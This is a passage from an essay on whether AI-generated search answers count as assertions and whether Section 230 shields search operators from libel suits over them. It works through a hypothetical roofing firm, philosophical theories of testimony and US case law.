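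| Reports | "A former customer says they aren't licensed any more." | The customer said something to that effect |
| Points | "There's a blog post about them. Have a look." | The post exists and is worth reading |

If Harlow still has its licence, only the assertion is false, but the others can still mislead. The homeowner asked whether the firm was any good, and someone who replies with a damning quotation and no comment seems to think it is at least partly true. If she reports the story without saying it came from the customer, she has asserted it.

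Hinchman discusses a case in which someone says that philosophers discussed the liar paradox long before St Paul, then adds "don't take my word for it" and names an ancient book to look in. Hinchman thinks the speaker still asserts the claim but no longer invites the listener to trust her for it. If she had said "No, I'm not sure", she would have taken back the assertion too. One of the paper's referees thought the reference made the telling stronger. Hinchman answers that it strengthens only the assertion, but the referee has a point about how it sounds, because people who can name the book usually seem surer of themselves.

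Speakers can also say something tentatively. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, compares asserting with speculating. If Ruth says "I'd guess they're licensed", her guess is true or false in the same circumstances as the assertion would be, but she doesn't present herself as having good grounds for it. A hearer could still learn from Ruth's guesses, but only if the hearer knew that they were nearly always right. Goldberg concludes that the weaker the speaker's commitment, the more work is left to the hearer. The same goes for a hearer who can't tell whether the speaker was asserting or guessing.

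### Four things that vouching supplies

Vouching for a claim means taking responsibility for its truth, so that others may rely on it and complain if it is false. A speaker who fully vouches for a claim gives the hearer four things, and theories differ on which are essential.

| What the speaker supplies | What it means | Where it is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Her statements on such matters are usually true | Lackey's theory that people learn from statements |
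| Sincerity | She believes what she says | Williamson's norm, since nobody knows what they don't believe; also one of Moran's conditions for a good reason |
| Readiness to give reasons | She can defend the claim or say who can | Brandom's account of assertion, and McMyler's and Goldberg's accounts of passing challenges back |
| Acceptance of blame | The hearer can hold her to account if the claim is false | The assurance view of Moran and Hinchman |

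A speaker can offer any of these without the others. An honest fool can be sincere without having good reasons, and a barrister may have excellent reasons for a case that she privately disbelieves. Accepting blame matters only if the speaker can be held to it, since a roofer's guarantee is worth nothing once the roofer has left town. A hearer doesn't always need all four, because Stella lacks sincerity and her pupils still learn biology from her. The list is more useful for working out what is missing in a given case and who might supply it.

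An object, like a person, can supply reliability. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from indicators, which people can use to find things out. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks, which are indicators. The accuracy studies of synthesized answers measured only reliability. For readers to get the other three as well, the model, the operator or someone else has to supply them. Whether the model could do so depends partly on whether an AI system can assert anything.

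## Whether the machine, the company or no one asserts the answer

An AI Overview that reads "The owner of Harlow Roofing served a prison sentence for tax evasion" looks like an assertion because it is a plain statement in reply to a question. The homeowner will probably take it much as if Ruth had said it. Philosophers disagree about whether the system, the company that runs it or the people who wrote the web pages assert it. Some think nobody does, because the sentence is closer to a reading on a dial, or to a move in a game of make-believe.

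### The case for the system

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) compare two airport announcements. An employee says over the loudspeaker that a flight is boarding at gate 12, which is clearly an assertion. A computer then makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. It sounds the same and serves the same function, and passengers learn where to go for the same reason. Freiman and Miller conclude that the computer also asserts something. They call its announcement quasi-testimony, meaning machine output that closely resembles testimony and conforms to a norm like those for human testimony.

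The argument works well for airports, where an airline decides what its announcements should contain and takes the gate number from its own schedule, but nobody decided what the answer should say about the owner of Harlow Roofing. Freiman and Miller describe machine assertion as scripted in advance and tied to one context, which was fair in 2020 but doesn't fit a language model. Read strictly, their definition might also exclude invented claims from quasi-testimony, because they break the norms of testimony. That would be odd, since a human lie is still testimony.

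Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three more reasons to take the idea seriously, though they don't fully accept it. Developers train chatbots to be informative, so informing people is arguably part of what the outputs are for. Chatbots also switch between modes, such as fiction and factual answers. A false sentence counts as a hallucination in a factual answer but not in a short story, which makes sense only if the factual answer presents it as fact. Finally, chatbots mostly behave as someone who has asserted something should. They defend and explain their claims, and withdraw them when a user shows that they are wrong. This last reason is weaker for an AI Overview, because readers have less opportunity to challenge it than they would in a conversation.

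Users treat chatbots as speakers. Petruzella (2025) observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, and that nobody does this with a thermometer. Petruzella relies partly on readers' own experience. The observation also only shows how people treat chatbots, which may not actually be speakers.

Models also seem able to apply the rules of assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested them with Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", which can be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. It compared models' judgments about what a speaker called Robin could say in 12 situations, including some where she was only teasing or reading aloud. The judgments mostly fitted a rule that Robin may assert only what she believes. But applying this rule to Robin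 doesn't show that it binds the model, since a person can know the rules of chess without being in a game.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models make assertions, but do so badly. On this view, a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar claims knowledge it can't have. This assumes that any sentence in the form of an assertion is one, but the same sentence printed in a phrasebook doesn't assert that a meeting is at 3 PM.

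### What the system may lack

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. If a machine prints a falsehood, he thought, it has broken down rather than lied. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, replies with the example of a navigation system whose engineers have taken money from a coffee chain to send drivers past its shops. The directions deviate from the truth by design, so Nickel counts them as insincere. Freiman and Miller add a real case, in which call centres tell callers their place in the queue using numbers that the designers think will stop them hanging up. Both examples involve deceit, but by the engineers and designers, so they support the view that the company is the speaker more than the view that the machine is.

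Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and one trained further for correctness may meet it but still fails the second. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a sanction works only if people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of a chatbot's accuracy, and training on human feedback makes the model sensitive to this in a way, but Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that today's systems have interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaints button, and so responds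 to criticism without being punished.

Almotahari reaches the same conclusion from how people treat each other in conversation. People who converse cooperatively respect each other's reasons for talking, and this respect has to be returned. A homeowner who walks off while Ruth is explaining what she knows about Harlow owes her an apology, but a person who closes a browser tab while a model is still writing owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the model had no such respect to return, so it was not cooperating. It was not asserting either, since assertion, in his sense, requires the ability to cooperate. He says passengers may learn the gate number from either announcement, but not in the same way.

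He uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for speech that passes on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should, and he accepts that the everyday sense is much broader. He also makes an exception for an employee who reads out announcements like a robot, who may not be cooperating any more than the computer is. But passengers would still hold the airline responsible for the gate number, and Harlow would still have reason to complain if a search engine told customers that Harlow's owner had been in prison. Arguing that the system lacks respect for the reader doesn't affect either complaint.

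Others, including Quattrociocchi and colleagues, say that models track patterns in text without understanding anything or forming beliefs about the world. The evidence is mixed. Williams and Bayne describe experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. A state that tracks truth and affects what the model writes is at least somewhat like a belief.

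Williams and Bayne therefore place chatbots in between. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has not quite asserted that she went to the zoo, but she is close. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do something similar, though with a different mix of abilities. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, doubt that a speech act can be partial, since a person either promises or doesn't. Williams and Bayne answer that children acquire the abilities behind assertion gradually, so a sharp boundary is unlikely. They seem right about toddlers. But nobody holds a toddler responsible for a damaging claim, and if a system only half asserts a falsehood that damages Harlow, Harlow still has to find someone to complain to.

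### Whether the theory is too human

All these objections use human abilities as the standard for machines. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever suggest changing that standard. They would take each proposed rule of assertion (assert only what is true, only what you have warrant for, only what you know) and ask whether a machine-learning system could follow it. Where a theory depends on incidental facts about humans, they would generalise it to cover machines too. Freiman, in later work from 2024, likewise calls the theory of testimony anthropocentric.

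Cappelen and Dever's view has some merit, since a rule such as "assert only what is true" mentions no beliefs or feelings, and a system could conform to it more or less well. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever haven't produced the general theory or shown that it beats the existing ones. Marsili's talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* proposes a compromise in which machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. This would explain why people are inclined both to say that machines assert things and to deny it.

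A wider definition of assertion could make it correct to say that the system asserted the prison sentence, but the system would still have no money, reputation or licence to lose. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a related point about Brandom's view of assertion as a move in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. It argues that people confer the standing to take part in that practice, so no list of abilities can establish that a machine has it, and accountability can't pass to the machine. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the premise, because people could in principle confer the standing on machines, as they have on companies. Companies, however, have assets and officers that a court can reach.

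### The company as the speaker

Nickel separates the content of a machine's words from their force, which is what somebody does with them, such as stating, asking or threatening. The machine can supply the content while the force belongs to a person or a company. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy whole wheat flour. The father doesn't know the brands or the price, so his daughter has to work out what to say in the shop, but anyone who wants to know why they bought that flour should ask him. Nickel thinks holding a computer accountable for its words is absurd, because it "cannot vouch for its own reliability".

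Green and Michel also see artificial speakers as proxies for people. Williams and Bayne report one of their examples, a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department implicitly endorses. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't speak on anyone's behalf. Their reply is fair for a chatbot that someone uses to draft a poem, but weaker for an AI Overview, because Google decides when one appears, gives it a product name and puts it above everyone else's links.

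Another objection, from Butlin and Viebahn, is that a proxy must either read out a script or choose the words herself. A proxy who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion, but Google wrote no script about Harlow. A proxy who is free to choose the words makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks, so she needs the abilities that the proxy account was meant to make unnecessary.

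The claim about prison is a hard case for this account, since nobody at Google foresaw, read or believed it. Nickel anticipated the problem with the example of a route planner. It can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no human has ever considered, including a roundabout at step 110, and no engineer is their source. He still thinks that responsibility can be assigned to whoever deploys the system. Otherwise, he warns, a company whose automated ticket seller missed a price rise might say that the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions.

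People speak for organisations in a similar way. If a press officer wrongly tells a reporter that a factory has closed, the company has announced a closure, even if every director knows the factory is open. The company gave the officer the job of answering such questions, and the officer made the mistake while doing that job. Google built its system to answer questions like "Is Harlow Roofing reliable?", so a false answer still falls within the task Google gave it. The comparison is imperfect because the press officer has a mind and can say where the story about the factory came from. Google's engineers can look up which pages the system retrieved, but if the system invented a claim, there is no one who can tell them where it came from.

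*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* develops this difficulty. In speech, a particular speaker makes commitments to a particular hearer, and naming the owner as the responsible party doesn't create those commitments. Ruth can give the homeowner her reasons, but nobody at Google can, because nobody there has heard of Harlow. So the proxy account is more convincing as a proposal about who should answer for the sentence than as a description of who asserted it. Nickel comes close to saying this himself, since he thinks legal and institutional norms will partly determine on whose behalf a computer speaks.

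### The people who wrote the pages

Perhaps the real speakers are the people whose pages the system retrieved. Nickel counts summarizers as mere media, like telephones, because the ones he describes extract whole sentences from a text and tidy them up without adding conclusions. In Freiman and Miller's example, Constable Azoulay is on patrol and wants to know how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, and the question passes through two other people before it reaches Betty. Her reply, "I'm fine", comes back the same way. Only Betty vouches for her health, and the others are responsible only for passing the message on accurately.

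This suits the faithful paraphrase of the blog (version C) quite well. A homeowner who follows the link and asks how the blogger knows about the licence is asking the right person. But the fit is not perfect, because the paraphrase doesn't mention the blogger. When the paperboy said "She's fine, Constable", the constable had sent him to ask and knew whose message it was, but a homeowner who doesn't open the link may think the search engine has checked a register.

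In the case of the fraud verdict (D), the message changed along the way. The newspaper vouched only for there being a lawsuit, so it would be unfair to ask its reporter to defend a verdict that the reporter never mentioned. In the bankruptcy case (E), the notice about Harlowe is true, and its author said nothing about Harlow. In the case of the prison sentence (F), no one is in Betty's position. Millions of people wrote the text from which the model learned how sentences about tax evasion are usually worded, but none of them said this about this man.

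A summary can also be wrong when every source is right and the system copies each one accurately. Suppose one page says that roofers in the state lose their licence if their insurance lapses, and another says that Harlow's policy ended in March. An answer that combines them might tell the homeowner that Harlow is unlicensed, when Harlow had only changed insurers. Neither author drew that conclusion. Synthesized answers are meant to combine sources, so the page authors are the testifiers only when the system just repeats what they wrote.

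### Readings and make-believe

If no one asserts the answer, a reader might treat it like a thermometer reading. Freiman and Miller report an example of Goldberg's in which Sam takes his daughter's temperature and gets 38.2°C. The makers may have assured him that the thermometer is generally reliable, but they gave no assurance about this reading, and Sam alone answers for believing it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, take a similar approach to AI systems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They set aside whether the systems have justified beliefs and base trust on demonstrated competence, on whether people can test the outputs and show them to be false, and on good epistemic behaviour.

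A track record is a good reason to trust something, but a thermometer measures one quantity and an AI Overview may be about anything, so being right about when museums opened is weak evidence that it is right about roofers. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka also finds problems with classifying beliefs from conversational AI as instrument readings and proposes a new classification.

The comparison with thermometers doesn't free the makers of responsibility either. Freiman and Miller describe how early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists had to adjust them against one another for generations, so instruments are reliable because people make and keep them reliable. Goldberg later accepted that the norms makers follow give users legitimate expectations. A wrong temperature also harms only the people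 who act on it or those in their care, whereas a search engine's answer can contain a false accusation of crime against a third party.

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe, in which users treat the chatbot as a character who can talk. Users can still learn about the world this way, just as someone told that a town is on the heel of Italy's boot learns where the town is without thinking that Italy is a boot. Williams and Bayne object that on this view a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop, and they think the difference goes beyond that. The view also does little to excuse a false answer. Telling someone that the town is on the toe still sends them to the wrong place, and a homeowner looking for a roofer has not agreed to join a game of make-believe.

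Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, discusses a related argument by Ruyant that language models represent what would be appropriate to write, not the world. Reynolds doesn't dispute this but asks instead whether a new error can come to light and change the output. The people who wrote the training text had often checked and corrected one another, and a model inherits patterns from that but not the ability to check. With the same words and the same meaning, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is well supported if it comes from a calibrated test with logs, and poorly supported if a model writes it because such numbers are common in lab reports.

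Retrieval helps because it connects the system to current records. If the state suspended Harlow's licence this morning, a model working from its training alone couldn't report the suspension, but a system that retrieved the state register could. For Reynolds, though, the evidence must be sufficiently independent and lead to a better output. A system that retrieves only the blog is connected to the blogger's current opinion but can't detect that it is false.

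### Who could vouch for an AI Overview

When Ruth vouches for a claim, she supplies all four parts of vouching herself. For an AI Overview, they are spread over several parties.

| What vouching needs | The model | The operator | The authors of the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Fairly good on tested questions, unknown for small firms | Controls the training, the retrieval and the checks | Varies from page to page |
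| Sincerity | Disputed; perhaps some belief-like states | Can believe in the system, but has no view on most sentences | Only for what they wrote |
| Readiness to give reasons | Can generate reasons, which may not be why it wrote the sentence | Can trace the sources, but can't defend an invented claim | Only for what they wrote |
| Acceptance of blame | Has nothing to lose | Can correct, apologise and pay, if it accepts the blame or a court imposes it | Only for what they wrote |

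The last column is empty for the claim about prison, and the model and the operator together don't make up one honest speaker. The homeowner has received an answer that reads like Ruth's word but doesn't provide what her word does. This is a good reason to say no one has fully asserted the claim.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) warn that AI may prevent testimony from being attributed to human beings, or leave people responsible for claims they never asserted. They hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for belief, since a person can reasonably trust a good thermometer whose maker has gone out of business. The requirement is more plausible for complaints, because someone has to receive them.

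But a company can be responsible for words it didn't assert. Suppose a pharmacy's labelling machine malfunctions and prints "take ten tablets" where the doctor prescribed one. No one at the pharmacy believed this, decided to say it or read it before the bottle left the shop, so arguably no one asserted it. The pharmacy is still responsible, because it chose the machine, gave the label to a patient who would rely on it and could have checked it. None of these reasons depends on whether the machine has beliefs or can be punished.

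The same reasons apply to an operator, though not necessarily with the same force, because no one can read every AI Overview before it appears, as a pharmacist can read every label. How much care an operator owes is therefore a separate question from whether its system asserts anything. It may owe different care to the homeowner, who chose to rely on the sentence, than to Harlow, which had no choice. An operator can also be responsible for the sentence without having sincerely asserted it, so a legal rule that applies only to speakers may not cover an operator that a rule about making or publishing the text would cover.

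## Whether Section 230 covers a generated answer

Before a US court considers whether a search answer was false or careless, it may have to decide whether anyone can sue the operator over it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, blocks most lawsuits against online services over what other people write. Because of it, Harlow Roofing could sue the blogger over the story about its licence but would lose a suit against Google for linking to the blog. The dispute is over whether generated answers also count as something other people wrote.

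### How the law came about

Congress was reacting to two libel cases. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the plaintiffs sued CompuServe, an early online service, over a newsletter that another firm had written and uploaded. CompuServe had no chance to read it before subscribers could, so a federal judge in New York treated the company as a distributor, like a bookshop, and ruled in its favour. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an anonymous user had accused a brokerage firm of fraud on Prodigy's message boards. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and removed offensive posts. A New York state judge held that this control made it the publisher of the posts it left up.

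After the Prodigy ruling, a service was legally safer if it never looked at its users' posts than if it tried to clean them up. Two congressmen, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove the legal risk of moderating. One part of it protects services that remove offensive material in good faith, but the part that protects them from liability for what other people post has mattered much more. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this second protection continues even after the victim of a post complains, so online services don't have the duty that a bookshop has once it knows a book is libellous.

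### What a defendant has to show

Under Section 230's main provision, nobody who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". A defendant must therefore show that it provides or uses such a service, that the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from somebody else. Search engines easily meet the first requirement.

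Harlow's libel claim would treat Google as a publisher, because libel requires publication. It is less clear whether the homeowner's claim would. If an answer wrongly described Harlow as insured and the homeowner lost a deposit, a lawyer might argue that Google had designed a defective product or given too little warning. Judges disagree about whether such arguments avoid Section 230. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* criticises a 2025 decision by a federal judge in Rhode Island, who allowed a suit against the company behind an anonymous tip service over the service's design, after false tips led police to confront someone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that another judge treated a chatbot as a product without addressing Section 230. But the homeowner lost money only because the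 answer was false, so many judges would probably still see the claim as a complaint about publishing.

The harder requirement for a generated answer to meet is that the information come from somebody else. The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", two parties can both be responsible for one sentence, and Google can't win just by showing that a blogger helped create it.

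Almost anything a website does to a post might count as developing it in part, so courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com, a site for finding someone to share a home with, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and filtered listings by the answers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. But the site kept its protection for a box where users could write whatever they liked, even though some wrote discriminatory things there.

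The judges also gave an example that fits search answers well. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message or trims it for length keeps the protection, but loses that protection by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal the artwork, because the deletion creates the libel.

A defendant that loses the protection hasn't lost the case. It only has to defend itself as a newspaper would.

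### Snippets and map pins

Search engines have nearly always won lawsuits over ordinary results. O'Kroley's suit against Google is closer to a case about a generated answer than the court's remarks about spaces and fonts suggest. O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a result in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before his name. The words came from an unrelated case in the same collection of court reports, and Google's snippet had joined the two entries with an ellipsis. Nobody had accused O'Kroley of anything, so the false impression came from how Google's software excerpted the page. Google still won because it had added no words of its own.

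In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), locksmiths complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were listing scammers who pretended to be local businesses. Some of the scammers' websites gave a false address and others only a rough location, and the search engines showed both as pins on a map. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the pins were just another way to present what the scammers had provided, and that the software treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. A pin is more exact than a rough location, so this case is about as close as the older ones come to a search engine restating a source in its own way.

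Defendants do worse when they add words or assemble something new. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog roundup includes a case about a Missouri state senator who reposted a false claim about who had carried out a shooting. The judge held that Section 230 did not cover the caption the senator had added. In another case, a California judge held that LiveRamp, a data company, was responsible for the profiles of people it had allegedly compiled from their online and offline activities. A profile built from scattered facts is fairly similar to an AI Overview about a person, although LiveRamp had allegedly also tracked the people itself.

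### Arguments for covering generated answers

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, which she compared to autocomplete and ordinary search. Supporters of this view often emphasize the user's role in producing the output. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes one supporter who says that the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide". She concedes that this would be hard to prove in court. The argument is good when someone tells a chatbot to write that Harlow's owner went to prison, but it is much weaker for search, because the homeowner only asked whether the firm was reliable, and Google's system may have added queries of its own.

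A better argument is that the law protects "information" that comes from others, and a summary can pass on that information in new words. The services that qualify under the statute's definitions even include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or translate it. If Google translated the blogger's post into Spanish, few people would say Google had become the source of the story about the licence, and it is hard to see why a faithful paraphrase in English should be different. But the definition only determines who can claim the protection. A service that digests content can still produce content of its own, and the argument doesn't apply to a claim that isn't in the sources.

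Supporters also say that the tool is neutral. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), discussed in Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a federal appeals court protected Facebook's algorithms even though they had suggested Hamas content to users. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) explains how the same reasoning might protect an AI company whose system processes every input in the same neutral way. Google does use the same procedure for true and false answers, but in the older cases someone else had written the content. A website that assigned crimes to roofers by rolling dice would be neutral, but it would still be the only source of the accusations.

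A search company that rents its model from another firm can also argue that the firm that made the model provided the text. That firm is an "entity", as the definition requires, whereas a chatbot by itself probably isn't. But the search company usually chooses the pages and writes the instructions, so it would probably still be responsible "in part".

The practical case for protection is that companies would otherwise withhold useful tools. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, accepts that Section 230 may not protect AI companies in most cases but opposes excluding all generative AI from it, because responsibility can depend on the prompt and the company's safeguards. She expects the legal risk to be too great for smaller companies in particular. The worry is reasonable for search, because an operator that had to defend every sentence might stop answering questions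 about small firms, even when a true answer would help the homeowner. But this supports a new protection from Congress more than a broader reading of Section 230 by judges.

Miers seems to have moved toward a similar view. She told Brown that a chatbot's answers express its developers' own editorial framing, which makes the companies at least partial creators of those answers and puts them outside Section 230. She now expects generative AI to need its own immunity, and thinks liability is hard to justify when a user has deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards.

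### Arguments against

Cox, who helped write the law, disagreed with Miers's earlier view from the start. Brown quotes him telling The Washington Post in 2023 that a service loses its immunity if it helped create or develop the content, so "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates something illegal. Cox is a good source on what worried Congress in 1996, but his reading doesn't bind judges, who have to apply the words that Congress passed.

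People also often quote a remark Justice Neil Gorsuch made in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and that the law does not protect such content. But he was assuming this in order to ask a lawyer a question, and the court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. The remark may not help Harlow much anyway, because Gorsuch took his list of activities from the statute's definitions, and an AI Overview that summarises three web pages looks more like digesting content than writing poetry.

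In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that the purpose of Section 230 does not support immunity for companies whose programs write defamatory answers. He says Congress decided not to hold companies liable for carrying other people's harmful messages, but made no such decision about companies that create messages nobody else had expressed. If a program turns text that contains no accusation into a damaging accusation, Volokh says, the company behind it has surely materially contributed to what is unlawful. He adds that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

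Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, answers the objection that a model only rearranges what people have already written. She borrows Volokh's point that human beings also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have come across, and that this doesn't excuse them when the result is a libel. Baughman has a professional interest in the question, since she is listed as one of the activist Robby Starbuck's lawyers in the judge's opinion in his libel suit over Google's AI (Adams 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Her argument is still sound, but she applies it to cases where the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it, so it doesn't settle what should happen when a blogger wrote the falsehood first.

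Gray and Block would go further and treat AI search engines in general as material contributors. They compare an AI Overview to an academic review article, which makes an original contribution even though it discusses other people's studies. That is true of review articles, but the *Roommates.com* test doesn't measure originality. If a reviewer accurately reports a study that later turns out to be false, the reviewer has written something new without contributing to the falsehood.

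Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, draws a more useful distinction between extracting text and generating it. She told Nolan that immunity often still applies when AI extracts quotations, snippets or sources, as a search engine does, but that a chatbot's new text looks "far more like authored speech". The distinction works well for a copied line and for an invented prison sentence. A faithful paraphrase is harder to classify, because the system generates the words but takes the claim from someone else.

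### Two rulings on the same day

The closest rulings so far are about advertising. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California decided two cases about scam Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. The scammers were running pump-and-dump schemes, in which they persuade people to buy a cheap share and then sell their own holdings once the price rises. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* quotes both decisions at length.

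In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a tool from Facebook's owner, Meta, that adds its own text and images to an advertiser's message. For example, an advertiser who wants to promise enormous weekly returns gets a set of advertisements containing that promise and other language the tool selects as likely to work. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' inspiration, but he wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

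In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, and the judge dismissed the case. He reasoned that the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, and that Meta's tools for spreading advertisements were content-neutral. The two decisions are easy to compare because they involved the same judge, defendant and type of fraud. They differed in whether Meta's software had allegedly written part of the advertisement or only helped people to see it.

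Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), from the same court, in which the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. The judge in that case let the suit continue partly because Meta's tools had allegedly adjusted the advertisements' appearance to attract more attention, which is a smaller contribution than writing the text.

The Technology & Marketing Law Blog suggests *Bouck* could mean that Section 230 covers a model's verbatim copies but nothing new that it writes. On that reading, Harlow would have a strong case. The scammers at least told Meta's tool what they wanted to promise, whereas the homeowner told Google nothing about Harlow. Even a faithful paraphrase of the source blog might count as Google's creation, because the tool in *Bouck* also elaborated on somebody else's message. But the plaintiffs alleged that the tool had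 generated some of the false statements itself, so the judge didn't have to decide whether Section 230 covers a paraphrase that adds nothing false.

*Bouck* is also a fragile precedent. Judge Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the law firm Finnegan quotes him as saying that Meta would lose its immunity if the evidence supported them. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, point out that the ruling does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs then lost in June 2026 because of the same argument that had got them past Section 230. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped to make the false statements, this was really a securities fraud suit, which a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing under state law. In July another judge agreed in two similar cases. Harlow would not have this problem, since its complaint has nothing to do with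 buying shares.

Courts disagree even about services that only choose what to show. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's personalised recommendations were its own expression and so outside Section 230, though it suggested that videos a user finds by searching might be different. New York's highest court left the question open in that state in November 2026. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the court dismissed claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because the Buffalo gunman's own decision broke the chain of causation, and that it upheld Section 230 dismissals only for some other services.

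### The six versions of the Harlow result

If Harlow sues Google for libel, then in all six versions Google provides an interactive computer service and the claim treats it as a publisher. The versions differ in whether somebody else provided the false information.

| Version | What the source provided | Does Section 230 protect Google? |
|---|---|---|
| A: link with snippet | The false claim, in the same words | Yes, and this is settled |
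| B: quotation with its source | The false claim, in the same words | Likely yes |
| C: faithful paraphrase of a false page | The false claim, in other words | Open |
| D: overstatement of a true page | A milder claim, which was true | Likely no |
| E: merger of two firms | A true claim about a different firm | Likely no, but Google has an argument |
| F: claim in no source | Nothing | Likely no |

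The law on ordinary snippets (A) clearly favours Google, which could leave the blogger's sentence up even after Harlow showed it a current licence. The result should be the same for the quotation (B), because Google's system adds only the words "According to a former customer's blog", which are true. Harlow might make the new argument that Google endorses a single damning quotation by placing it at the top of the page as the answer to a question about reliability.

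The paraphrase (C) is the hardest case. Google could say that the blogger made the false claim and that its system only changed the claim's form, as the search engines did with the locksmiths' locations. Harlow could reply that Google's system composed the sentence and, by leaving out the blogger, made a customer's grievance look like an established fact. That fairly describes the effect on the reader, but under ordinary libel law, a person who repeats an accusation is usually responsible for it even if they name their source. Naming the blogger would therefore not have made it lawful for a newspaper to print the accusation, so it is harder to argue that omitting the name made it unlawful. Google has the better argument if a court looks only for a material contribution to the falsehood, but Harlow does if the court asks who created the sentence.

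The overstatement (D) is very like deleting the word "not". The newspaper reported only that a customer had sued, and the system added the verdict, which is what would ruin a roofer. A court could treat smaller changes differently. Changing the newspaper's "sued for fraud" to "accused of fraud", for example, would have done little or no extra damage.

For the bankruptcy (E), Google could rely on O'Kroley's case, in which its software also associated a man with someone else's legal troubles. A plain link to the notice about Harlowe, shown to someone who had searched for Harlow, would certainly be protected. But in O'Kroley's case, every word came from the page, and an ellipsis showed where text had been cut. "Harlow Roofing has filed for bankruptcy" is a complete sentence that does not appear on any page, and a reader cannot tell from it that two firms are involved.

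Harlow's case is strongest on the statement about prison (F). Google would have to argue that the information came from the homeowner's question or from the millions of texts used in training, but none of them contains it. The table entry is "likely" only because no court has yet ruled on this kind of answer.

### Why there is still no ruling on search

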